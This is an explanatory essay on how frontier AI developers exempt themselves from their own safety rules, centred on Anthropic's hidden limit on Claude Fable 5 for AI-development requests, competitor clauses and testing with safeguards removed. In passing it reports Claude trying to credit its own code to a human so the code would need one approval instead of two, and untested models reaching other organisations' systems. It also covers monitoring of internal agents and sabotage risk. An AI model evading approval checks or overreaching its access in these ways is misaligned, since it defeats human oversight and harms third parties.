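# When AI developers exempt themselves from the safety rules they set for others

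## What it means for a developer to exempt itself

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They write safety rules for their customers, argue publicly for rules that would cover their rivals, and publish rules for themselves. They also largely decide when one of these rules does not apply to their own work. Self-exemption means that a developer does not apply one of these rules to itself.

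The term is neutral. A company can have a very good reason for letting its own testers do what it forbids the public, or no reason beyond convenience. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of what the rules are, who must follow them, and who decides whether someone has broken them.

### Rules for users, for rivals and for oneself

Most people meet a developer's rules in its usage policy, the contract terms that list what customers may not do with its models. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct prohibitions. Anthropic had the longest list, with 69, and OpenAI had 46. Developers back these lists with safeguards. They train models to refuse some requests, use classifiers to block certain inputs and outputs, monitor use, and limit who gets access.

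Inside the company, those safeguards may be off. A helpful-only model is a version that complies with every request, including harmful ones. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers routinely experiment with such models and withhold them from the public because users could misuse them or come to harm. One reason to have them is to measure what a model can do. If a model refuses to write an exploit for a software flaw, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have written one. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it gives outside evaluators of its models' hacking ability versions with reduced safeguards so that the capability tests are accurate. The results then go into a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The system card for Claude Opus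 4.8 includes the model's results on hacking tasks without safeguards.

Anthropic exempts its own evaluators from a rule it sets for users. Its usage policy prohibits customers from bypassing Claude's guardrails without permission, but evaluators run Claude without those guardrails as part of their job. The same pattern can extend well beyond testing. Anthropic's 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, describes safeguards on using that model to develop frontier language models, which is Anthropic's own line of work.

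Much of this falls under internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Researchers disagree about which systems count. Stix and colleagues include only those available exclusively to the developing organisation. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) include any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can also buy it. The second definition is more useful for self-exemption, because a model on general sale can still run under different rules in its maker's own research.

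Stix and colleagues suspect that the internal rules tend to be laxer. Safeguards often reduce a model's capability, so developers are under pressure to drop them, and wanting to look reliable to customers is a weaker motive to keep them when no customer sees the model. In April 2025 they rightly called this speculative, but Anthropic's later account supports part of it. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its new standard. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, using tools such as a browser or a code editor.) Staff could evidently use weaker configurations, though Anthropic did not say in the post how often anyone did.

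It is harder to tell when a developer has exempted itself from a rule it urges on rivals. In the same post, Anthropic called for the industry to adopt a verifiable mechanism for coordinated pacing, meaning an agreed limit on how fast companies advance capabilities. A company that campaigned for such a limit but asked that its own largest training run fall outside it would be exempting itself. A company that continues at full speed before any agreement exists is not, because the rule it proposed was meant to bind everyone at once. Similarly, a person who votes for higher taxes does not owe the extra money before the law passes. Anthropic nonetheless reported some pauses of its own, including a halt of several weeks to its riskier training environments.

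The rules that developers publish for themselves are mostly safety frameworks, which link dangerous capabilities to the protections that the company promises before going further. For example, a company may promise to have certain defences in place before it releases a model that can give a specified level of help in making a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, eight set conditions for halting development, and all twelve provide for their own revision. Where no law backs them, the frameworks are voluntary commitments that no court or regulator can enforce as such.

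A developer can exempt itself from its own framework openly, by rewriting it or by using a competitor clause, which lets it relax a safeguard or promise because of what rivals do. It can also do so by accident. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* includes the promise that models reaching certain capability thresholds will get additional safeguards, and from May 2025 the company released models with classifiers against biological-weapons help. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article based on Anthropic's own risk report, those classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors and not by Anthropic, had access to those platforms. A software flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. This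 looks like a gap and not a declared exemption, but the flag existed because the company treated internal use differently, and that treatment was extended to tens of thousands of people whom few would call internal.

These kinds of rule sometimes overlap. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as both an "internal guidebook" and a model for industry standards, so when it departs from the policy, it breaks both its own rule and the one it recommends to others.

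### Whom the usage policies bind

Anthropic and OpenAI both revised their usage policies in October 2026. Anthropic's new policy takes effect on 12 November, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. OpenAI's takes effect on 20 November.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to "anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products or services". Taken literally, that includes an Anthropic engineer who types a question into the Claude app. The policy's list of examples includes app users, developers and businesses, cloud customers, and the end users of other companies' products, but not Anthropic's own staff or agents. An unreleased model on the company's servers is hard to describe as a product or service, so an engineer working with that model is probably not covered, though the text does not settle the point.

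Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are a contract between "you" and Anthropic, PBC, and they incorporate the usage policy. A company cannot make a contract with itself, so under these terms Anthropic has the right to enforce the policy's prohibitions but owes nobody a duty to observe them in its own research. Anthropic also makes users responsible for what the agents they build or deploy do through tools, browsers and connected systems. When Anthropic itself deploys the agent, there is no customer to take that responsibility.

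OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) govern "your use of OpenAI services", and its *Terms of Use* (2026) are an agreement between the individual user and OpenAI OpCo, LLC. OpenAI forbids users to circumvent its safeguards, do unsolicited safety testing, or use its models' outputs to train substitutes for them. The training ban also covers work that someone else does on the user's behalf. The policy does not mention OpenAI's own employees or agents.

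Staff who are exempt from the public rules may still have to follow internal ones. Employers commonly set terms for the use of company technology, as Klyman points out, and a developer can discipline an employee far more severely than it can a customer. Outsiders rarely see those terms. Charnock and colleagues say developers should disclose their acceptable use policies for staff and the uses they prohibit for internal models, such as letting a model change its own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or send code into production unsupervised. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the internal rules are looser than the public ones or in some respects stricter.

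### Who writes, who obeys, who judges, who punishes

Any enforced rule has someone who writes it, someone who is subject to it, someone who judges whether it has been broken, and someone who imposes the penalty. Legal systems usually divide these roles among different parties, but a frontier developer often does not.

| Role | Speed limit | Usage policy | Voluntary safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
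| Writes the rule | Legislature or road authority | Developer | Developer |
| Is subject to it | Drivers | Users | Developer |
| Judges a breach | Court | Developer | Developer |
| Imposes the penalty | Court | Developer | Developer, if anyone |

In the usage-policy column, the developer has three of the roles. Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors for violations, and if the company suspects one, it may warn the user or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. OpenAI lets users appeal, but it handles the appeals itself. Klyman found that developers alone decide what counts as acceptable use and seldom disclose how they enforce their policies. This is a lot of power, but other businesses have it too. Gyms and airlines also write rules for their customers and remove people who break them, and the customer is at least a separate person who can complain or leave.

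Under a voluntary safety framework, one company can hold all four roles. It sets the capability threshold, builds the model, runs the tests, judges whether the model stays below the threshold, and would have to stop itself if it found that the model had crossed it. The framework therefore depends on self-assessment, a developer's own judgement of whether its model is safe or its conduct keeps its rules. The table simplifies here, because all twelve frameworks that METR compared include some intention about oversight, whether by people inside the company or outside it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with the framework it has published, but the developer still writes that framework.

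A person who holds all four roles may do nothing wrong, but no one else is responsible for noticing if they do.

### Exemption and fair difference

Some differences in treatment are legitimate. In many countries a police driver may exceed the speed limit on the way to an emergency, and few people resent this, for three reasons. The law states the purpose of the exemption. Ambulance and fire crews, who have the same need, get the same permission. The driver's use of it also leaves records that others can check, such as a dispatch record, a radio log or camera footage, so a court can later find that there was no emergency. Without these conditions, the exemption would rest only on the driver being a police officer.

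Any exemption a developer gives itself raises three questions: whether the developer has stated the reason for it, whether the same reason would excuse others in the same position, and whether an outsider can check how the developer uses it.

Testing a model's hacking ability without safeguards does fairly well on the first two. Anthropic has stated its reason for doing this, and it gives the same permission to outside evaluators and some early partners. Its usage policy also lets customers do security research on systems they own, or with the owner's authorisation, and a developer probing its own model on its own machines is in much the same position. The comparison fails when a test reaches other machines, as happened in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude models without cyber safeguards gained access to other organisations' systems. The practice is weakest on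 checking. Anthropic has said it plans to work with METR on an independent review, but an outsider who comes in after an accident sees less than one who was there before it.

OpenAI's ban on training substitutes is harder to defend on the question about others. OpenAI's stated safety reason is that training on its outputs can transfer capabilities to a new model without the safeguards. Yet the ban covers only models intended as alternatives to OpenAI's own. A rival that promised excellent safeguards would still need permission, while someone training a model that did not compete could leave safeguards out without breaching this clause. OpenAI might answer that competing models are the capable ones and so the dangerous ones. That is reasonable, but the same argument would apply to OpenAI's own next model, where the only assurance is that OpenAI will add the safeguards itself. A similar clause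 in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* bars customers from using its services to train competing models.

Outside safety researchers often want to do what a company's own testers do, and for the same reason. Klyman cites a 2024 finding that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from their usage policies. Researchers now have more ways to get exceptions. Anthropic lets customers apply for adjusted safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and OpenAI grants approved partners exceptions case by case. Under both arrangements, the developer decides which outsiders qualify, while its own staff need no outsider's approval.

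The usual check on a developer is a third-party audit, in which an outside body examines the developer's claims and conduct. An embedded evaluator goes further, working inside the company with continuing access to its models and staff. Charnock and colleagues describe a more limited arrangement, in which David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security for internal agents. He found several new vulnerabilities, although the company's own staff had presumably examined the same systems for much longer.

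Lawmakers also grant research exemptions, which free research, testing or development from duties that apply to marketed products. Because a legislature writes these exemptions, they are not self-exemption on their face. In practice, though, the developer often decides which of its activities to call research, and if nobody checks that decision, the developer is exempting itself with the legislature's permission. Kwon and Casper, in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), argue that the blurred boundary between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" could let working internal systems escape the rules entirely.

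People who accept these distinctions still disagree about how much discretion a developer should have, and their views fall roughly into four positions. Some hold that a developer that takes safety seriously should be free to exempt itself, because its research needs that freedom and because restricting it would only help less careful rivals. Others would keep the rules voluntary but make them public, trusting that a company that breaks a published promise will lose reputation, customers and staff. A third group holds that no one, however honest, should judge their own case, so someone outside the company has to decide whether an exemption is sound. The most suspicious group holds that safety rules protect the companies that write them, and that these companies intend the rules to bind customers and competitors but not themselves.

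## Claude Fable 5 and the limit on AI development work

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model that deliberately gave weaker help to people building frontier AI models, without telling them. A day later, after an outcry, the company apologised and made the limit visible but kept it in place. Anthropic had given a written safety reason for restricting other people's work. It also uses Claude to build frontier AI models, so one can ask whether that reason applies to its own work too.

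### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two configurations of one model. Anthropic lifted some safeguards for Claude Mythos 5 and released it only to vetted partners. Claude Fable 5, the public version, has the same weights plus extra classifiers. If a classifier detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation (training one model on the answers of another), Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered instead, and the user got a notice.

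Under a fourth limit, which worked differently from the others, Fable 5 would still answer requests "targeting frontier LLM development", but less well than it could. An LLM is a large language model, such as Claude. Anthropic gave three examples of such work: pretraining pipelines, which run the first and largest stage of training; the infrastructure that spreads a training run over many chips; and the design of the chips. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage that described this limit, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied the original onto his blog.

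Anthropic named three ways of doing this. It could modify the prompt, so that the model received different text from what the user had typed. It could use steering vectors, which are numbers that engineers add to a model's internal activity as it runs to change its behaviour. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training only a small set of weights. It seems to have been hard to weaken a model in just one respect. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which Anthropic treated as possible signs of distress in the model, though it reports that the version it launched did not increase those signs.

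Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These figures are a poor guide to how much the limit mattered, because very few organisations train frontier models or do closely related research. A limit could affect most of them and still reach fewer than 0.1% of customers. Outsiders also couldn't check the estimate, because the affected users did not know that the limit had affected them.

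Anthropic's stated reason for the limit was that recent models can speed up their own development. A model that writes good training code helps its makers build the next model sooner, and the next model may help even more, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic said it worried about the overall pace of AI development, though it was unsure how severe the risk was. It worried more specifically about helping other developers build systems as dangerous as Anthropic's without matching safeguards, a concern it had already raised in a February 2026 risk report. It added that its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and that a technical limit would avoid helping the people most willing to break those terms.

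### The outcry and the reversal

The passage was on page 13 of a 319-page document, and Anthropic's launch announcement listed the other three limits but left this one out. Readers found it within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected reactions from people who do not usually agree. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly released models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, objected to the restriction itself and expected it to slow down people who use AI for medical research. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic was still letting itself use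 its top model for the restricted work.

These critics made three complaints without separating them. They objected to secrecy, because users paid for a model and could not tell when they were getting a worse one; to restriction, because researchers lost the best available tool for part of their work; and to asymmetry, because Anthropic kept for its own research what it withheld from everyone else's. A person can hold any of these complaints without the others. For example, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had fully legitimate reasons to stop others from developing frontier models with Fable 5, even if some were purely competitive, but he still thought the secrecy was a serious mistake.

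Late on 10 June, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.8 would openly take over flagged requests, as it already did for requests about hacking and biology. In the apps, users now see which model has answered them. Software that sends Fable 5 a flagged request through the API gets a refusal with a reason, and its developer can choose to have a weaker model answer instead.

Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the limit, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, and Anthropic had wanted to release the model quickly with few false alarms, but it now called hiding the limit the wrong trade-off.

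I find no reason to doubt that explanation, since anyone trying to get round a filter learns something from each refusal.

 

But secrecy also kept users from reporting mistakes, a problem the statement did not mention. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* gives an example from the biology filter. Its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got a downgrade, but the same question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. By contrast, a researcher who was given a worse answer about distributed training without being told would not have known there was a mistake to report.

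The reversal addressed the secrecy but left the restriction in place. It may also have widened the restriction, because Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The revised system card omits the 0.03% estimate and gives no new one. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. The asymmetry remained, since Anthropic announced no change to its own use of Claude.

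### Terms against competing models

Anthropic defended the remaining restriction partly by saying that its terms forbid using its model to create competing AI systems and that such a ban is standard across the industry (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

OpenAI's ban on using its outputs to train competing models supports this for at least one large rival. Anthropic's wording is broader. Its consumer terms, as users quoted them in June 2026, barred people from using Claude to develop competing products, including "to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Asking Claude to find a bug in a script that trains a competing model could well break those terms, while asking ChatGPT to do the same would not obviously break OpenAI's ban, which concerns what goes into a new model's training.

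The two companies had already fallen out over this. In August 2025 Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had breached its terms by using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that AI companies routinely test each other's systems to measure progress and improve safety, and that it was disappointed because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluation. The companies were partly arguing about different things, since Anthropic objected to the coding and OpenAI defended evaluation. Neither argued that a developer should be free to use a rival's model to build its next one.

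The Fable 5 limit is broader than a contractual ban on competing models in one way and narrower in another. A contractual ban depends on what the customer intends to do, and the company usually enforces it afterwards by closing an account. The Fable 5 limit relies on classifiers that use only the content of the request. It can therefore affect an academic who studies why large training runs fail and competes with nobody, because the academic may ask the same questions as an engineer at a rival company. The engineer can still use Fable 5 for ordinary programming, which Anthropic says the classifiers should mostly not affect, even if that work ends up helping a competing model.

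Anthropic also gave Quiroz-Gutierrez a national-security reason. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries catch up, for example by optimising their chips. This is a reason to restrict some customers, but it does not explain why a university in California should get the weaker model, unless Anthropic cannot tell the university from an adversary.

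Mowshowitz's defence avoids these difficulties, because a company needs no safety argument for refusing to help its competitors. But that defence treats the limit as an ordinary commercial term, whereas Anthropic presented it as a safeguard. A heading in the system card's section on the model's welfare combines the two descriptions, calling the original measures "competitive use safeguards". One heading is weak evidence of a motive, and a measure can serve both safety and business. Still, the safety reason can justify the limit only if it also holds when applied to Anthropic.

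### Claude in Anthropic's own research

While Anthropic was preparing to limit outsiders, its staff were using Mythos 5 extensively in their daily research and engineering. Anthropic cites this use in the same system card as evidence that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. It drew examples of the model's failures from a sample of 886 such uses. In one example, Claude tried to credit its own code to a human so that the code would need one approval instead of two, but a permission check blocked the attempt.

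Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold for models that automate AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of such automation. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 met neither condition. It said the model was speeding up the company's work meaningfully but was well short of doubling the overall pace, with most of the gain in engineering and less in research judgment.

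Anthropic's position is slightly awkward because it judged the model helpful enough to frontier development that outsiders should get a weaker version, but not helpful enough to cross the threshold that would raise concern about its own use. The two judgments are compatible, since a modest speed-up can matter in a close race. But both rest largely on Anthropic's assessment of its own model, and both left the company free to continue.

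In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The measure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At AL3 it does large portions of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

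Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and noted that its own models made the ratings. The index therefore relies on self-reporting by both the company and the system whose work it measures. Having a quarter of the work at AL4 also does not mean that research goes a quarter faster, because people may still spend their time checking results or waiting for computing power. Even so, Anthropic has little apparent reason to invent a figure that makes its own position look more awkward, and the direction of change agrees with its earlier reports.

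Most of this research appears to aim at making models more capable. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research, and about 12% of the computing power for research that AI carried out itself. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work. The true shares for safety are probably somewhat higher, but Anthropic is still using Claude for the kind of work that it limited for others.

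### Howard's argument

Willison also reproduced Howard's argument that Anthropic had this the wrong way round. Spelled out, it goes as follows:

1. The frontier is set by the most capable model in existence, so it advances only when someone builds a better one.
2. The most capable model is also the best tool for building a better one. Anthropic's reason for the limit depends on something close to this.
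3. The company that owns that model is furthest ahead. If it stops using the model for frontier research, it stops pushing the frontier forward with it.
4. Everyone else is behind. If they use the model, they catch up with the frontier but do not move it.
5. So a company that wants to slow the frontier should bar itself from using its best model for this work, and let everyone else use it.

Howard added that this would also prevent a dangerous imbalance of power, since the leader would not be the only one with the best tool. He does not want to slow AI development, but he argued that a company that has the best model and says it wants frontier AI development to slow should, to be consistent, start with itself.

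The fourth step is the weak one. A company that starts behind can overtake the leader, so the frontier need not stand still, though Howard wrote that it would "by definition". Suppose the leading developer's model scores 100 on some scale of capability, a close rival's scores 95 and a university's scores 60. If access to the best model adds ten points to whatever each of them builds next, the university's next model scores 70, but the rival's scores 105 and moves the frontier.

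Anthropic had close rivals in June 2026. In its own published comparison, Fable 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 80% to 58.6% on one set of programming tasks, but by only 84.3% to 83.4% on another, where the two models ran under different test software. OpenAI also had the money and chips to act on whatever it learned. Howard could reply that if a rival took the lead, his rule would apply to that company, which would have to bar itself in turn. But each change of leader would still move the frontier, and the new leader would have to agree to stop. The third step also has a gap, because a company that gives up its best model for research can still make progress with its staff and older models.

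What remains is a narrower argument that seems right to me in substance.

 

Anthropic's limit applied to its closest rivals and also to universities and small laboratories, whose use of Fable 5 for this work would do little to advance the frontier. It did not apply to Anthropic itself, which had the strongest model, a large research staff and unrestricted access. If the worry is the overall pace of AI development, the rule exempts one of the main contributors to it.

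### Anthropic's reason applied to Anthropic

Anthropic's general worry that AI development may be going too fast applies to its own work at least as much as to anyone else's. When Claude improves a training pipeline at Anthropic, it speeds up the field just as it would at another company.

Anthropic had answered this before the dispute began, in a paper on AI systems that help build their successors. It called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause frontier development. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic held that one laboratory pausing alone would only change who leads. That is a fair reason not to stop alone, and it also counts against Howard's proposal. But every rival can make the same argument, so it is not a reason for them to go slower while Anthropic carries on. The Fable 5 limit also differed from a proposed shared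 pause because it took effect immediately and bound only Anthropic's customers.

The more particular worry does distinguish Anthropic from other developers, at least in principle. If they would build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, helping them adds more risk than helping Anthropic does. But this reason would also favour any developer with safeguards as good as Anthropic's, and the classifier classifies requests by subject, regardless of the developer's safeguards. Anthropic was already setting up a programme to give vetted biologists access to capabilities that it withheld from the public. A similar arrangement for careful AI developers would fit the stated reason better than a limit on everyone.

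It also matters who decides that Anthropic's safeguards are good enough. In the February 2026 risk report that it cited for its worry about other developers, Anthropic also argued that the risk of its own models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. The claim, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, may still have been true. METR later ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but METR wanted more time and information to be confident. Neither review compared Anthropic's safeguards with those of its rivals, and this reason depends on that comparison.

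Another reason for Anthropic to treat its own use differently is that it can watch Claude much more closely on its own systems than on a customer's. It notes this in the system card when discussing the risk that Claude might undermine research at another AI company. Mint reports that by August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000. If the monitoring works as Anthropic describes, this difference is real and is a good answer to the fear that Claude might sabotage the research it is helping with. But it doesn't address the worry about pace, because even perfectly supervised agents speed up the work.

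Outsiders could not settle much of this in June, when they had only the system card and a few external tests. In September Anthropic repeated its plan to embed evaluators from several organisations. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the evaluators would get access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to what the company's employees have. They could then examine how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure, and whether its own research runs under safeguards that it would accept from a rival.

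## The case for letting responsible developers exempt themselves

People who would trust a careful developer to exempt itself rely mainly on two arguments. The first is that a developer must sometimes run a model without its safeguards to learn what the model could do in the wrong hands, or whether the safeguards work. The second is that the world may be less safe if a careful developer holds back while careless ones carry on. The first argument mostly concerns what a company does with its models internally. The second has had more effect on published safety frameworks, because several companies have written it into theirs.

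### Testing with the safeguards off

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could help someone make a chemical weapon. In pre-mitigation testing, the developer runs the model without safeguards, often as a helpful-only version, to find out how much it can do. In post-mitigation testing, the developer turns on the refusals and classifiers and has testers attack them to find out how much help a customer could get.

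Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers need to test models both before and after adding safeguards, because either test can mislead by itself. For example, two models with safeguards might each give useful answers to 2 out of 100 dangerous requests, while without safeguards one would answer 80 and the other 3. Post-mitigation testing finds no difference between them, but if a thief copies the weights and trains the refusals away, only the more capable model becomes dangerous. The weaker model's good score is also weak evidence that its safeguards work, since they had almost nothing to block, and they may fail if the developer reuses them on a stronger successor. Pre-mitigation testing would reveal the difference in capability, but it could not show whether the public gets 2 useful answers from the more capable model or 60.

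Bowen and colleagues tried a version of this on four models of the time. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability from chemistry questions harmless enough that the models would answer them. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70–75% right, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and the other three complied with fewer than 15%. Because GPT-4o and o1 had similar chemistry scores, it took both measurements to show that GPT-4o combined high ability with frequent compliance. The researchers call this a proof of concept, and newer models have replaced all four, so the method matters more than the specific results.

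These researchers needed a model without safeguards for the same reason a developer's own testers do, but they couldn't get one and had to use a workaround. That need supports exempting qualified testers wherever they work. Bowen and colleagues accept this and recommend giving government AI security institutes access to pre-mitigation models under strict security.

The argument for exemption is very strong for testing, at least, because most safety frameworks call for tests that require it. METR compared twelve frameworks and found that seven included an intention to test models in a way that does not underestimate their full capabilities. A test that stops at the first refusal would miss some of those capabilities. A developer that runs a helpful-only model to avoid this is exempting its staff from the usage policy so that it can follow its own safety framework.

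### From tests to everyday use

The need to test a model justifies switching off only the safeguards that would hide the result. To learn whether a model can write an exploit, testers have to remove its refusals, but they don't have to connect it to the open internet or stop recording what it does. A model without refusals arguably needs tighter isolation than usual. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached other organisations' systems during tests, which suggests as much.

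The case for an exemption is weaker for everyday internal use. An engineer who asks a model to tidy up a data pipeline does not need one that would also explain how to culture a pathogen. The engineer might prefer a model with fewer safeguards, since classifiers sometimes block harmless work and monitoring costs money. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring has an overhead of about 20% in computing power. But customers face false alarms and delays too, so if inconvenience justifies exempting the engineer, it should also justify exempting customers.

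A better reason for looser internal rules is that a company has few employees and can watch them. When Anthropic revised its framework in October 2024, it required intensive adversarial testing of safeguards for models on general release, but only access controls and monitoring for models limited to internal use, safety testing or sufficiently trusted users. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which records this revision, also records a May 2025 decision to stop requiring the third level of security to hold against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat came from large numbers of people getting access to unguarded models, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to that risk.

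That reasoning is sensible for misuse if the insiders really are few and vetted, but both conditions are doubtful when 50,000 people are on Anthropic's feedback platforms. It also has little relevance to the risk that the model itself might do harm, for example by sabotaging the research it is helping with, because a model inside the company has more opportunity to do that than one answering a customer's questions.

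Both leading companies accept that internal use needs limits at some point. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has a section on increasing safeguards before internal use and further development. Under the framework, models with "High" capabilities, which significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, need safeguards before release and security controls during development. Models with "Critical" capabilities, which open up new routes to severe harm with no ready precedent, need safeguards during development even if the company never plans to release them.

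Anthropic goes further in its recommendations for the industry. Once models can automate AI research, it thinks a developer should account for internal tools that are less restricted than its products, probably with an internal usage policy that even the chief executive could not bypass. But Anthropic lists this among the measures it cannot promise to follow if others don't. Its own plan is to log all critical development activity and use AI to search the logs for trouble. Competition, rather than necessity, has to explain this difference, because testing a model doesn't require giving the chief executive unrestricted access.

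### If only the careful developer stops

Suppose three companies are close to building a model that could automate AI research, and only one of them has good safeguards. If that company stops for a year, the other two still get there at about the same time. When the careful company resumes, it has older models to study, fewer customers and less influence over the rules, and the companies with the weakest safeguards are now in the lead. The pause has improved safety very little and may have reduced it.

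Anthropic gave this reason for version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. It called the difficulty a collective action problem, meaning that each company would do better if all held back but may do worse by holding back alone. Anthropic conceded that the situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The reasoning works if rivals would carry on anyway, and if the careful company reduces risk by staying in the race more than it adds by speeding the race up. Anthropic could not establish either point just by stating its intentions. A strong model from a careful company also gives its rivals a target and their investors a reason to spend. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, partly blames the companies. He said in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*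 that they had stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

Developers have also sometimes stopped alone. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that September "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said it had decided this independently of any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A leading developer can evidently survive a stop of several weeks. It is much less clear that it could survive the year-long stop in the example, and the argument from comparison is most persuasive about long stops.

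### Competitor clauses

Companies have used this argument to justify allowing themselves to keep building when they would otherwise have promised to wait, and to weaken a model's safeguards because a rival's are weaker. The second permission is harder to defend, since a company can stay competitive without lowering its safeguards to the level of its least careful rival.

By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks had referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models when judging their own risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit in London, compiles the wording they used. The table summarises three companies' provisions, including Anthropic's later change.

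| Framework | Situation | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe | Loosen its own restrictions | Consult the government |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
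| Anthropic, from February 2026 | Anthropic has no clear lead, and some close rival lacks strong safeguards | Continue without a promised delay | If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, publish an analysis and get approval from the board and a separate oversight trust |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards in that area | Confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |
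| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Its model is no more capable, in any meaningful way, than public models with weaker security | Adjust its security levels | None in that passage |

OpenAI argues that a rival's release without safeguards raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. If dangerous instructions are already available elsewhere, withholding another copy protects fewer people. OpenAI announced the conditions together with the permission, but critics still singled out the clause, Fortune (2025) reported. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the whole framework.

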